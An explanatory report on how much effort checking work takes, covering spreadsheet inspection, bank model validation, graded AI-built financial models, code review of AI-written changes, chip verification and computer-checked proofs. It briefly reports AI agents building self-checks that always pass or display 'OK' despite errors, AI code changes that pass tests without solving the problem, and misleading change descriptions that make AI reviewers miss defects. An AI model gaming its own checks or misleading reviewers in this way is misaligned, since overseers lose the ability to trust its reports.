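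If all errors were equally easy to find and each student searched independently, three students would miss only 0.37³, or 5 percent, of the errors between them. They missed 17 percent, which suggests that some errors are hard for everyone to find. Panko found that inspectors did worse on cells with longer formulas. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that the groups' advantage came almost entirely from the kinds of error that individuals found hardest.

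The meetings themselves seem to have added little. In a later experiment, reported in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), everyone worked alone. The researchers combined the results of every possible group of three and calculated that these groups would have corrected 81 percent of the errors. A firm could therefore get most of the benefit by having three people inspect a spreadsheet separately and merging their lists of errors.

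*Thinking is Bad* recommends that the model's author first explain its requirements and flow to the inspectors, to help them notice omissions. The explanation serves as a partial specification, but an author who forgot the pension debt when building the model may also leave it out of the explanation.

Careful inspection also takes a long time. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that Panko's students needed about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with about 20 unique formulas. Inspectors who go faster find fewer errors. At the students' pace, a valuation with 200 unique formulas would take one person 7.5 hours and three people a combined 22.5 hours. In Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues' *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI on financial modelling, professionals took 11 hours to build each of two discounted cash flow models. These figures give a checking ratio of about 0.7 for one inspector and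 2 for a group of three. Professionals would probably inspect faster than students, but a reviewer who spends an hour on such a model is unlikely to have read every formula.

### The Reinhart–Rogoff spreadsheet

In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper on government debt and economic growth in 20 advanced economies. They reported that economies with public debt above 90 percent of annual output shrank by 0.1 percent a year on average. Supporters of austerity relied on the result.

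Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly tried and failed to reproduce the figures. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), one of his professors, Robert Pollin, at first assumed that Herndon must be wrong and pressed him for about a month before accepting that he was right. The failed replication showed a mismatch but not its cause. In April 2013, Reinhart and Rogoff gave Herndon their working spreadsheet, which revealed the cause.

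One formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49. Anyone with the file can see this by clicking on the cell. Readers of the published paper had only the averages, so they did not find the mistake for three years.

Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth*, found that the high-debt countries had grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year from 1946 to 2009, 2.3 percentage points more than originally reported. They had to redo the analysis but could use the original data. The wrong spreadsheet range accounted for only 0.3 points of the correction, according to a passage from the replication quoted by AlterNet (2014).

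Most of the difference came from decisions about which available data to exclude and how to weight the rest, such as whether a country with one year of high debt should count as much as a country with twenty. Correcting the Excel formula alone would have left average growth at about 0.2 percent, but many accounts blamed that mistake for the whole result, perhaps because it is easy to explain and nobody can defend it. Truthout reported that Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged their errors but maintained that these made little difference to their conclusion that high debt goes with low growth.

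### How banks validate their models

Banks use models to set prices, estimate loan losses and limit risk, so a mistake can affect thousands of decisions. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a case study, describes a new risk model that one JPMorgan office adopted in January 2012 after exceeding its risk limit. The model immediately appeared to halve the office's risk, but the bank soon found that staff had not implemented it properly and went back to the old one.

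For 15 years, American banks followed supervisory guidance known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the principle of "effective challenge", which means critical review by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get it changed. Validation normally happens before the bank first uses the model. It has two main parts:

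- Reviewing *conceptual soundness* means examining the design, the data, the assumptions and the developers' own tests. Validators may also compare the model with others.
- *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's results with what happened. It includes back-testing, which usually means checking earlier forecasts against later events.

The bank also monitors the model after approval, because changes in customers or markets can make a sound model unreliable.

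Back-testing needs many outcomes to tell a good model from a bad one. Suppose a model predicts that a bank's trading losses will exceed $5 million on 1 percent of days, but the true rate may be 2 percent. In a year of 250 trading days, the bank would expect 2.5 such days if the model is right and 5 if it is wrong. If the days are independent and the bank rejects any model with five or more such days, it will reject about 11 percent of correct models and keep 44 percent of wrong ones. With four years of results and a cutoff of 15 days, it will reject about 8 percent of correct models and keep 10 percent of wrong ones.

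A model that forecasts annual loan defaults produces one overall result a year. Even 10,000 loans don't provide 10,000 independent tests, because the same recession or drought affects many of them. Validators can test a model on older data that the developers did not use, but only if the bank has kept such data and past conditions resemble the future. The discounted cash flow example is even harder to check, because the forecasts for its first five years take five years to test and its long-term growth rate applies indefinitely.

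The guidance excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, so it would not cover an error like Reinhart and Rogoff's wrong averaging range. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, although banks still have to decide what controls those need. KPMG (2026) noted that the agencies plan to ask for information about both. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it engages in unsafe practices or breaks the law.

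### Grading financial models built by AI

Recent tests of AI provide some of the few measurements of how long experts take to check financial models. For *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick and colleagues had professionals build ten models, which took an average of 18.3 hours each. Grading took more than 2.5 hours per task, or about 14 percent as long. That figure appears to be for a single workbook, since AI agents built 20 workbooks and grading took more than 50 hours in total.

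That ratio leaves out preparation. A finance professional had written a detailed scoring guide for each task, with up to 140 criteria. Using these guides, people with finance degrees but little experience building models from scratch could grade the AI's work. Their scores had a correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert's and 0.986 with one another's, where 1 means that the scores rise and fall together perfectly. The remaining disagreements were mostly about whether someone else could verify and maintain the model, and rarely about whether a number was right.

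The graders also judged that one of the ten workbooks built by people would take longer to repair than to rebuild, compared with two of the ten by GPT-5.4 and six of the ten by Claude Opus 4.6, both models from early 2026. If rebuilding takes 18.3 hours, an expert who started from GPT-5.4's drafts would spend an average of 2.5 + 0.2 × 18.3, or 6.2 hours per task, not counting repairs to the other workbooks. Starting from Opus 4.6's drafts would take 13.5 hours per task, again without those repairs.

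Experts agree less about whether work is good enough to use than about its details. For Lau, Dücker and colleagues' *BankerToolBench* (2026), investment bankers wrote about 150 pass-or-fail criteria for each task, and the tasks take a banker five hours on average. Two bankers who graded the same AI output agreed on 84.6 percent of 1,356 criteria. Other bankers rated how close AI outputs were to something they would send to their boss. They rated none as ready to send unchanged, and when one banker rated an output favourably, a second agreed less than half the time.

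Some of the bankers compared outputs without using the criteria. Many later admitted they had forgotten to check whether key cells contained formulas or typed-in numbers. A workbook with typed-in numbers looks finished, but its results do not change when someone enters a different purchase price. The bankers could have found the problem in seconds by clicking on a few cells.

Lu and colleagues found that grading also becomes less reliable as items require more judgement. An AI grader matched the experts' consensus on 91 percent of nearly mechanical items, 85 percent of assumptions and 83 percent of valuation items. The AI agents that built the models also did worse on judgement. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, passed 93 percent of mechanical checks and 78 percent of judgement checks, while senior analysts passed 93 and 89 percent.

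A newer test suggests that as AI improves, its remaining errors are harder to catch. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 101 tasks, the longest of which would take a person an estimated 33 hours. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra working in Codex, met the standard for accuracy and quality on 16 percent of them. Among the Claude and GPT agents, misread instructions and poor professional judgement caused 85 percent of the failures to get the numbers right. In one workbook, an agent paid staff their full monthly salary twice a month. Someone who checks only whether the formulas calculate properly will miss this mistake, because finding it requires comparing the workbook with the instructions.

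Experts graded 12 of the attempts on every criterion, with a correct solution for reference. Poeltl and colleagues called this extremely time-consuming and used an AI grader for the other attempts. The AI grader matched 96.4 percent of the experts' 1,152 verdicts but missed 11 percent of the faults the experts had found.

The checks agents build into their own spreadsheets are a poor substitute for either kind of grading. GPT-6 Astra set one forecast to the average of the past five years and tested whether it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does. In a workbook by Grok 4.6, the overall status cell counted only cells marked "FAIL", so it displayed "OK" even when a check returned an Excel error.

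## Reviewing program code

A spreadsheet model is a kind of program, but most spreadsheets lack the tests that programmers usually write for professional software. A test runs part of a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. A computer can often run hundreds of tests in seconds whenever someone changes the program. Tests don't check everything, so many teams also have a second programmer read each change before it becomes part of the program.

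### What tests can settle

One function in the JavaScript library stdlib splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it wrongly returned three sentences, one for each exclamation mark. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) used this bug as a task in a trial of AI coding tools, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developer expected to need an hour without AI and fixed it in 24 minutes.

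A test for the repair takes a minute or two to write and runs almost instantly. It calls the function on the phrase and checks that one sentence comes back. If a programmer fixes the bug by deleting repeated punctuation before splitting the text, the test still passes, even though the function now returns "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!" and so changes the user's text. A stricter test would catch this, but someone would have to think of writing it.

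Someone has to read the code to answer other questions, such as whether the change duplicates functions the library already has, whether the next programmer will understand it, and whether the author understood the request. An author who misread the request will probably also write tests that check for the wrong behavior.

Security holes are often errors of omission. Suppose a customer views invoice 1041 on a website, at an address ending in that number. The tests confirm that the right invoice appears. If the programmer forgot to check who is requesting the invoice, the customer can change the number to 1042 and read someone else's, and every test still passes. Even a mathematical proof, which can cover all possible inputs, establishes only the properties that someone has written down.

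### Changes that passed the tests but not the maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often code that passes its tests is good enough to use. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent receives a problem and the project's code, and writes a change. Automated tests then check whether the change works.

METR recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who decide which changes these projects accept. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems, and 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged into the main program. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change.

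The share of AI attempts that the maintainers would have merged was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests, or 24.2 points lower after a correction for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Together, these gaps imply that about 58 of every 100 attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23, or 33 after the correction.

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

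- The change did not solve the problem, or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Only the last of these is mostly about maintainability. Tests are supposed to catch the first two, so they were incomplete even as a check on whether the code worked. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed without properly solving the problem. Many of Claude 4 Opus's failures were only in code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's improvement was mostly in that area. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models by the maintainers' standards.

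The gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so these differences may partly reflect how strict each maintainer was.

Passing the tests was therefore weak evidence that a change was ready. Failing them was strong evidence that it was not ready, because when maintainers looked at a small set of failed changes, covering 27 problems, they found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid solution. Tests can save reviewers a lot of reading by filtering out bad changes before review.

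METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally demand, and this favoured the AI models. But the models were at a disadvantage because each had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so newer models may do better.

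The maintainers also recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. Those two figures would give a checking ratio for code, but METR did not report them.

### When reviewers reject work that was good enough

The maintainers would have merged only 68 percent of the human changes, even though their projects had already merged all of them. Some of their rejections of AI work must therefore also reflect chance or a stricter standard than their projects had applied.

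METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, the rate at which maintainers accepted the human changes. If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's changes, its corrected rate is 50 percent. A model whose changes were as good as the human ones would have a corrected rate of 100 percent.

The correction assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI change as a good human one. The 68 percent figure is also imprecise, because it comes from 47 changes and has a margin of error of about 13 points. The corrected gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55 percent and about 30 points if it were 81 percent, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

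Many of the disagreements about human work were over finishing touches. On average, maintainers rated the human changes as 90 percent of the way to being mergeable. When METR counted a change as good enough if it was at least 80 percent of the way there, the uncorrected gap for AI changes fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points. A team willing to finish nearly complete changes by hand would therefore find more of the AI's work useful than the merge decisions suggest.

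### Time spent reviewing in the 2025 trial

The trial by Becker and colleagues, who also work at METR, is the best-known experiment on AI and programming speed. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI on. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown it measured is now mostly of historical interest.

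The researchers labelled screen recordings to measure how developers spent their time. On tasks with AI, developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4 percent waiting for it. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing and cleanup take about 11 minutes, more than half of the extra 19. This comparison is rough, because developers using AI also spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts or idle.

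Some of the review time produced nothing, because developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and often read, tested or modified code before rejecting it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and solved it by hand. Three-quarters of the developers reported reading every line the AI wrote, and all of them reported having to modify its code.

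Lijo re-analysed the trial's public data in October 2026 and found that the size of the slowdown depends on how it is averaged. The 19 percent figure is the typical proportional change per task. Total hours rose more, by 24 percent, because times with AI were more spread out and a few very long tasks add a lot to a total. Without an adjustment for the AI tasks happening to be slightly harder, total hours rose by 34 percent.

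The data also cannot show how often AI helped, because each task was done only once, either with AI or without it. Lijo calculated that AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the tasks. With only 16 developers, even the slowdown is uncertain, and one method for small samples gives a range from just below zero to 42 percent.

After another programmer had reviewed a change, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes on corrections when they were allowed to use AI and 9.7 minutes when they were not. Reviewers may have found more to correct in the AI-assisted work, but the difference could be due to chance.

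### Results with newer tools

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original trial were now 18 percent faster with AI, and newly recruited ones were 4 percent faster. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from no change.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks from the study because they might have to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helped most, so the true gain was probably larger. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble reporting how long each task took.

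Later evidence suggests larger gains from AI but is less informative about checking. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who knew that developers had badly misjudged their speed in 2025, gave lower estimates than any other group.

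METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compares two AI models, so it does not show how much time either saves compared with working without AI. The task was also unusually easy to score, since a clock can measure the program's speed. The gain may be smaller for work that a colleague has to read and approve.

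### Changes waiting for review

Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which lets colleagues read and discuss it before merging it. GitHub hosts much of the world's open-source code. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a GitHub report that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026.

Epoch AI, a research group, asked three AI models to estimate how long each change merged into OpenAI's Codex project would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, individual core contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8 percent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. At GDPval's average ratio of 0.27, a colleague would need about six and a half hours to review 24 hours' worth of work. The estimates are rough, since the highest of the three was typically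 2.5 times the lowest.

Coding agents have increased the amount of code written much more than the amount of software released. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* described an MIT and Wharton School study of more than 100,000 developers. Agents that edit code alongside a developer increased the number of lines written by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and software releases by 20 percent. If most of those lines ended up in pull requests, the average request became about five times as long. The researchers blamed "human bottlenecks" later in the process. Review is one of these, along with testing and deployment, but some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing.

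Research on public GitHub projects is more encouraging about whether people review agents' work at all. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 34 percent of projects with pull requests from agents merged all of them without review in May 2025, but only 13 percent did in February 2026. Projects still reviewed agents' changes less often than human ones, and merged them faster in every month studied. The data show whether someone left a review, but not how carefully they read the code or whether a programmer read the agent's code before submitting it.

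Companies that sell tools for managing programmers have published larger datasets, mostly from private firms. They have a commercial interest in showing that review is a problem. Pearson (2026), in *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down*, reports data from one such vendor, LinearB, on 4,800 teams:

| | Written without AI | AI-generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait before review starts | About 200 minutes | More than 16 hours |
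| Length of the review stage | 252 minutes | 194 minutes |
| Merged within 30 days | 84.5% | 32.7% |

Pearson interprets the shorter reviews as a sign of superficial checking. That may be right, but LinearB did not measure how thorough the reviews were. Reviews could also be shorter because reviewers can quickly reject a plainly bad change, or may have little to discuss when no human author is there to answer. The length of the review stage is not the same as the time reviewers spent reading.

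Another vendor, Faros AI, compared periods of low and high AI use at the same organisations. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports its finding that the median time in review rose by 441.5 percent and the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3 percent. This result and LinearB's finding of shorter reviews could both be true, because the two companies made different comparisons. If agents submit more changes than reviewers can handle, all changes, including those that people wrote, may wait longer even if reviewers spend less time on each AI-generated one.

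### Why a large change takes so long to check

A reviewer has to understand each part of a change and how the parts affect one another. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes for each part and one minute for each pair of parts. A change with four parts has six pairs and takes 26 minutes to review. A change with 12 parts is three times as large, but it has 66 pairs and takes 126 minutes, almost five times as long.

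Splitting the large change into three changes of four parts would reduce the reading to 78 minutes. This saves work only if the three changes are independent. Otherwise, the reviewer saves time by not checking how they affect one another, which is part of the review.

The evidence for this pattern is mostly indirect. LinearB advises programmers to keep changes below 300 lines because people can hold about that much in mind, but this is a vendor's rule of thumb. Size matters less than content. In its instructions to the AI judges, Epoch AI noted that a 500-line change that only renames things is quick to write, while 60 lines of subtle logic can take a day. The same is probably true of reviewing them, since a computer can confirm that a renaming was consistent, but somebody has to think through the subtle logic.

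AI tends to make changes larger. In the 2025 trial, developers who could use it wrote 47 percent more lines per hour they had expected a task to take. In LinearB's data, the largest quarter of changes had more than 400 lines each when developers used AI, about 290 when agents worked alone, and 157 when no AI was used.

A busy reviewer may spend the same half hour on a 400-line change as on a 150-line one, in which case more defects get through and have to be dealt with later.

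### Authors and strangers

Programmers can usually check their own code faster than a stranger can, because they know why each line is there. A stranger has to work that out from the code, and may not be able to. One developer in the 2025 trial described a line that existed only to keep the program working with an unusual kind of old data. The AI had no information about this data, and a new colleague wouldn't either. Either might delete the line as unnecessary, and a reviewer who was also unaware of the data would probably approve the deletion.

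Becker and colleagues found some support for the value of this knowledge. AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew well, and several said it was most useful for unfamiliar work. This evidence is indirect, because the trial measured how quickly people completed tasks, not how quickly authors and strangers review the same code.

Programmers who misunderstood the request will probably read their own code with the same misunderstanding, like the analyst who forgot the pension debt. Someone who didn't write the code will review it more slowly but may ask the question that exposes the mistake.

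When an agent writes the code, the person who submits it may know little more about it than the reviewer does. The team then loses the quick check that an informed author could provide. Pearson notes that reviewers of such changes often don't know whom to ask about them.

One response is to keep the reasons for a change with the code. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* describes Delta, a tool from the software company Zed in which programmers write, review and merge changes within their conversations with an agent. Zed turned off pull requests for Delta's own code, and 33 people had made 570 changes to it by mid-September 2026. Seeing the request and the discussion may help a reviewer tell whether the agent understood the task. These changes show that people can work this way, but they don't show whether reviewers catch more errors.

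### AI reviewers

Some of these problems may matter less as machines do more of the checking. An AI reviewer can read every line of a 400-line change without getting tired, and can start as soon as the change arrives instead of 16 hours later. If it also supplies an input that makes the program fail, as in Leike's example, a programmer can add that input to the tests so that they catch the same bug if it returns.

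METR points out that maintainers' standards may also change as agents write and review more code. Maintainers now reject long-winded code partly because people will have to read it later. That objection weakens if agents do most of the later work, but a bug that shows customers each other's bills on an invoice page remains just as serious.

How much code review AI can safely do depends on the share of real defects it catches, and there seems to be no good public figure for that. Nobody has a complete list of the defects in a real change, so a reviewer's misses are hard to count. Researchers can plant defects instead, but Lijo cites work showing that this can overstate how many a reviewer would normally catch. They can also use old changes that later turned out to contain bugs, but the fixes may have been in a model's training data.

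A single catch rate could mislead, because the rate can depend on how much the reviewer checks. In Lijo's experiment, which used short financial briefs rather than code, an AI reviewer could look up a limited number of figures in each brief. The same model caught 32 percent of the planted errors with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every figure. Code review has no equivalent of the nine lookups, because no fixed number of steps covers everything that could be wrong with a program.

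Misleading information attached to a code change can also make AI reviewers miss defects, according to a 2026 study by Alexopoulos and colleagues that Lijo cites. Removing the information restored the models' performance, but warning them about it did not. A description such as "minor cleanup, no change in behaviour" could have this effect, and an agent that has misunderstood its own change might write one.

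## Verifying chips and proving software correct

Chip companies try to find every serious error before manufacture, and they put at least as much effort into this as into the design itself. Errors are hard to fix later because the factory prints the chip's logic in silicon as a fixed pattern of transistors and wires. Correcting it usually means a *respin*, in which the company pays for new masks (the stencils that carry the pattern) and waits months for another batch, whereas a software company can send customers a corrected app the same day it finds a bug.

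Errors that reach customers cost even more. In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium processor learned that the chip got some divisions slightly wrong because a table inside it had missing entries. Intel took a charge of $475 million, largely to replace the chips. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions gave a wrong result, so an engineer who tried a billion would have had only about a 10 percent chance of seeing an error.

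### Why nobody can test every input

A 64-bit multiplier takes two numbers, each with 64 binary digits, so it has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A million computers, each testing a billion pairs a second, would need about 10¹⁶ years to test them all, which is nearly 800,000 times the age of the universe. A multiplier is also one of the simpler parts of a processor, because its answer depends only on the two numbers and not on anything the chip did earlier.

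Engineers simulate the design on a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, some chosen by hand and some random, and compare the results with those of a simpler model of what the chip should do. They measure *coverage*, the situations the tests have reached, such as a new request arriving when a queue is already full. They also write *assertions*, statements such as "this queue never overflows", and the simulator reports any test that breaks one. *Emulation* runs the design on special hardware fast enough to start an operating system.

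*Formal verification* uses mathematics to show that a property holds for every input, or to find an input for which it fails. For example, long multiplication of two 64-digit binary numbers produces one row for each digit of the second number, and each row is either zero or a shifted copy of the first number. If engineers prove that a circuit forms every row correctly and adds the rows correctly, they have proved that it multiplies all 2¹²⁸ possible pairs correctly. The proof covers the steps of the calculation, so its length does not depend on the number of pairs. Whole processors are usually too complicated for formal verification, so engineers mostly apply it to small, critical parts.

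A design can pass all of these checks and still fail because of how correct parts interact, as Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out. For example, one part might switch off a block of memory to save power while another is still writing to it. Each part meets its own specification, but nobody specified that the first has to wait for the second.

### What the industry survey found

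The best-known figures on the cost of checking chips come from a survey that Siemens EDA publishes every two years. Siemens EDA sells software for designing and verifying chips, so it has a commercial interest in showing that verification is difficult. According to its *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), the company designs the questions and analyses the results, and pays Wilson Research Group to carry out the survey.

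Verification took roughly half of project time in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, which covers 604 people, of whom 320 work on custom chips and the rest on chips engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The share seems to have changed little from 2018, when Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report* gave an average of 53 percent for custom chips.

Verification can take half of a project's time but more than half of its work if more people do it. Siemens EDA's *Part 8*, on the 2022 survey, reported about one verification engineer for every design engineer, and sometimes five to one for processors. Design engineers also spent 49 percent of their own time on verification. A typical project therefore had the equivalent of 1.49 people verifying for every 0.51 designing, a checking ratio of about 2.9. With five verification engineers per designer, the ratio is nearly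 11. These ratios are rough because they are based on peak headcount rather than hours worked.

They also count debugging, which took up 47 percent of verification time in the same survey, according to SemiWiki, a news site about the chip industry. Debugging includes repairs, which the checking ratio should leave out, but it also includes working out whether a strange result is an error. Even without any debugging, the ratio would be about 1.5.

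These ratios are well above 1, even though a checker can always repeat the original work. A second team could design the same chip from the same request, but comparing the two designs on every input would be as impossible as testing one design on every input. Both teams might also misread the request in the same way. Chip companies pay for far more assurance than a second design would give.

Design teams still rarely get a chip right the first time. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5 percent of respondents working on custom chips said their first version was good enough, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives 24 percent for 2022 and 32 percent for 2020. But Siemens EDA changed how it recruited participants in 2024, and its *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against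 comparing exact figures from before and after the change.

The fall from 14.4 to 5 percent is probably too large to be chance, even though 5 percent of 320 people is only 16. But many of the 2026 respondents work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify, so some of the fall may reflect who answered. Some of the other 95 percent needed respins because of problems with power, timing, firmware or security, rather than a missed logic error. Harry Foster, who leads the study at Siemens, says the data do not support any single explanation.

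### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians have also had trouble checking proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and said they were 99 percent sure it was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales then set out to write the proof in a form a computer could check, which took from 2003 to 2014.

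A proof that a computer can check spells out every step. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person might write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and note that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). A computer also needs the rule that allows the 2 to move outside the brackets, and a proof of that rule from the axioms. In Lean, the most widely used language for this work in mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. The kernel applies the same test whether a careful mathematician, a careless one or an AI system wrote the proof.

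Confirming a finished proof takes very little human time. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared full confidence in the proof a day after the announcement. Xataka reported that Nanoda, a separately written checker, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.

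The work has moved from the checker to the author, who has to write both the proof and a specification of what the chip or program should do. For software, the usual measure of that work is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls what every other program on the computer can do. Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced in 2009 that they had proved its code correct, using a proof of about 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of C. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including 9 spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Excluding those 9, the proof took about five times as much work as the kernel.

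At that price, few organisations would prove software correct unless a failure could kill people or expose many secrets. Klein and colleagues still had to assume that the compiler, the hardware and several hundred lines of low-level code worked properly.

### What AI changed in 2026

Two companies published Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups within three months of each other. Mathematicians had expected these proofs to take years to put into Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. A smaller project dealt with software.

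| Project | Lines of proof | Time | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| seL4, 2009 | 200,000 | About 20 person-years | A research team |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days | One researcher giving occasional instructions |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 24 days | 4 core and 27 other contributors |
| Part of the Move programming language | 39,000 | 27 working days | One researcher |

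Line counts are a poor guide to difficulty, because AI systems write long and repetitive proofs. Andrew Wiles' 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, and a reviewer found a serious gap in its first version after two months of intensive checking. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean version, with an Anthropic researcher occasionally telling them which parts to do first. A team at Imperial College London began the same job in 2024 and has funding until 2029.

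The 11-day figure excludes some of the work. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project, and the successful run reused some output from those attempts and files from the Imperial team. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, recompiling everything then took two more days, because the agents' platform had checked each theorem separately. A full build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores but can run unattended.

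The agents also checked one another's statements before trying to prove them and caught several that were false. On the last day, one agent approved a false statement after arguing that one case was fine, and another found the mistake by calculating that case. An uncaught false statement would have wasted time but could not have made the final theorem wrong, because the kernel would have rejected any proof of that statement.

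The longer project also found errors in work that mathematicians had relied on for decades. The original proof of the classification fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, as well as many typos and missing conditions. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues used a different argument to get around this problem. Even if all 31 contributors had worked all 24 days, the project would have taken about two person-years, a tenth of the total for seL4.

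The results in mathematics may overstate what the agents can do, since they were translating proofs that people had already written. New software doesn't come with such a proof. The Move project is a closer comparison. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified Move's borrow checker, which rejects programs that handle references to data unsafely (Lean, 2026). Claude did the routine parts and the repairs, while Sergey had to supply the new ideas, one of which took two days. The same work was estimated to take five to six months without AI, so by that estimate AI made it four to five times as fast.

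If the same speed-up applied to seL4, its proof would take between two and three person-years instead of 11, about the effort it took to design and write the kernel. This is only an illustration, because the Move estimate is a guess about work that nobody did. The speed-up may now be larger, since Sergey used models from late 2025 and early 2026, and the Fermat agents needed far less guidance a few months later.

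Proofs also need upkeep. When Anthropic moved the Fermat proof to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 of its 29,511 proof files needed individual repair. A proved theorem can stay as it is, but a company that changes its program every week has to prove each new version correct.

Chip companies have adopted AI widely, but mostly for parts of the verification process. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* found that 82.8 percent of respondents used it beyond trials, mostly for debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage, while 9 percent used it across the whole process. The survey defined AI broadly enough to include older machine learning methods. Respondents reported higher productivity and faster debugging, but these are their impressions, not measured times.

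### Whether the proof says what people meant

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads the Imperial project, discusses how much a Lean check establishes. Xataka summarises his four questions for any such proof: is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean? He noted that nobody had yet checked these points systematically for the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45 percent of which came with Lean code.

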